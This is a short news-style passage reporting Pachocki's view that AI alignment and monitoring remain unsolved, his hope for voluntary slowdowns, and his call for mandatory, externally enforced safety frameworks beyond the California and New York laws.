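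Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry shares safety standards. He also wants the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. That would go further than the California and New York laws and give people outside a company some say in whether a model is ready for its staff to use.
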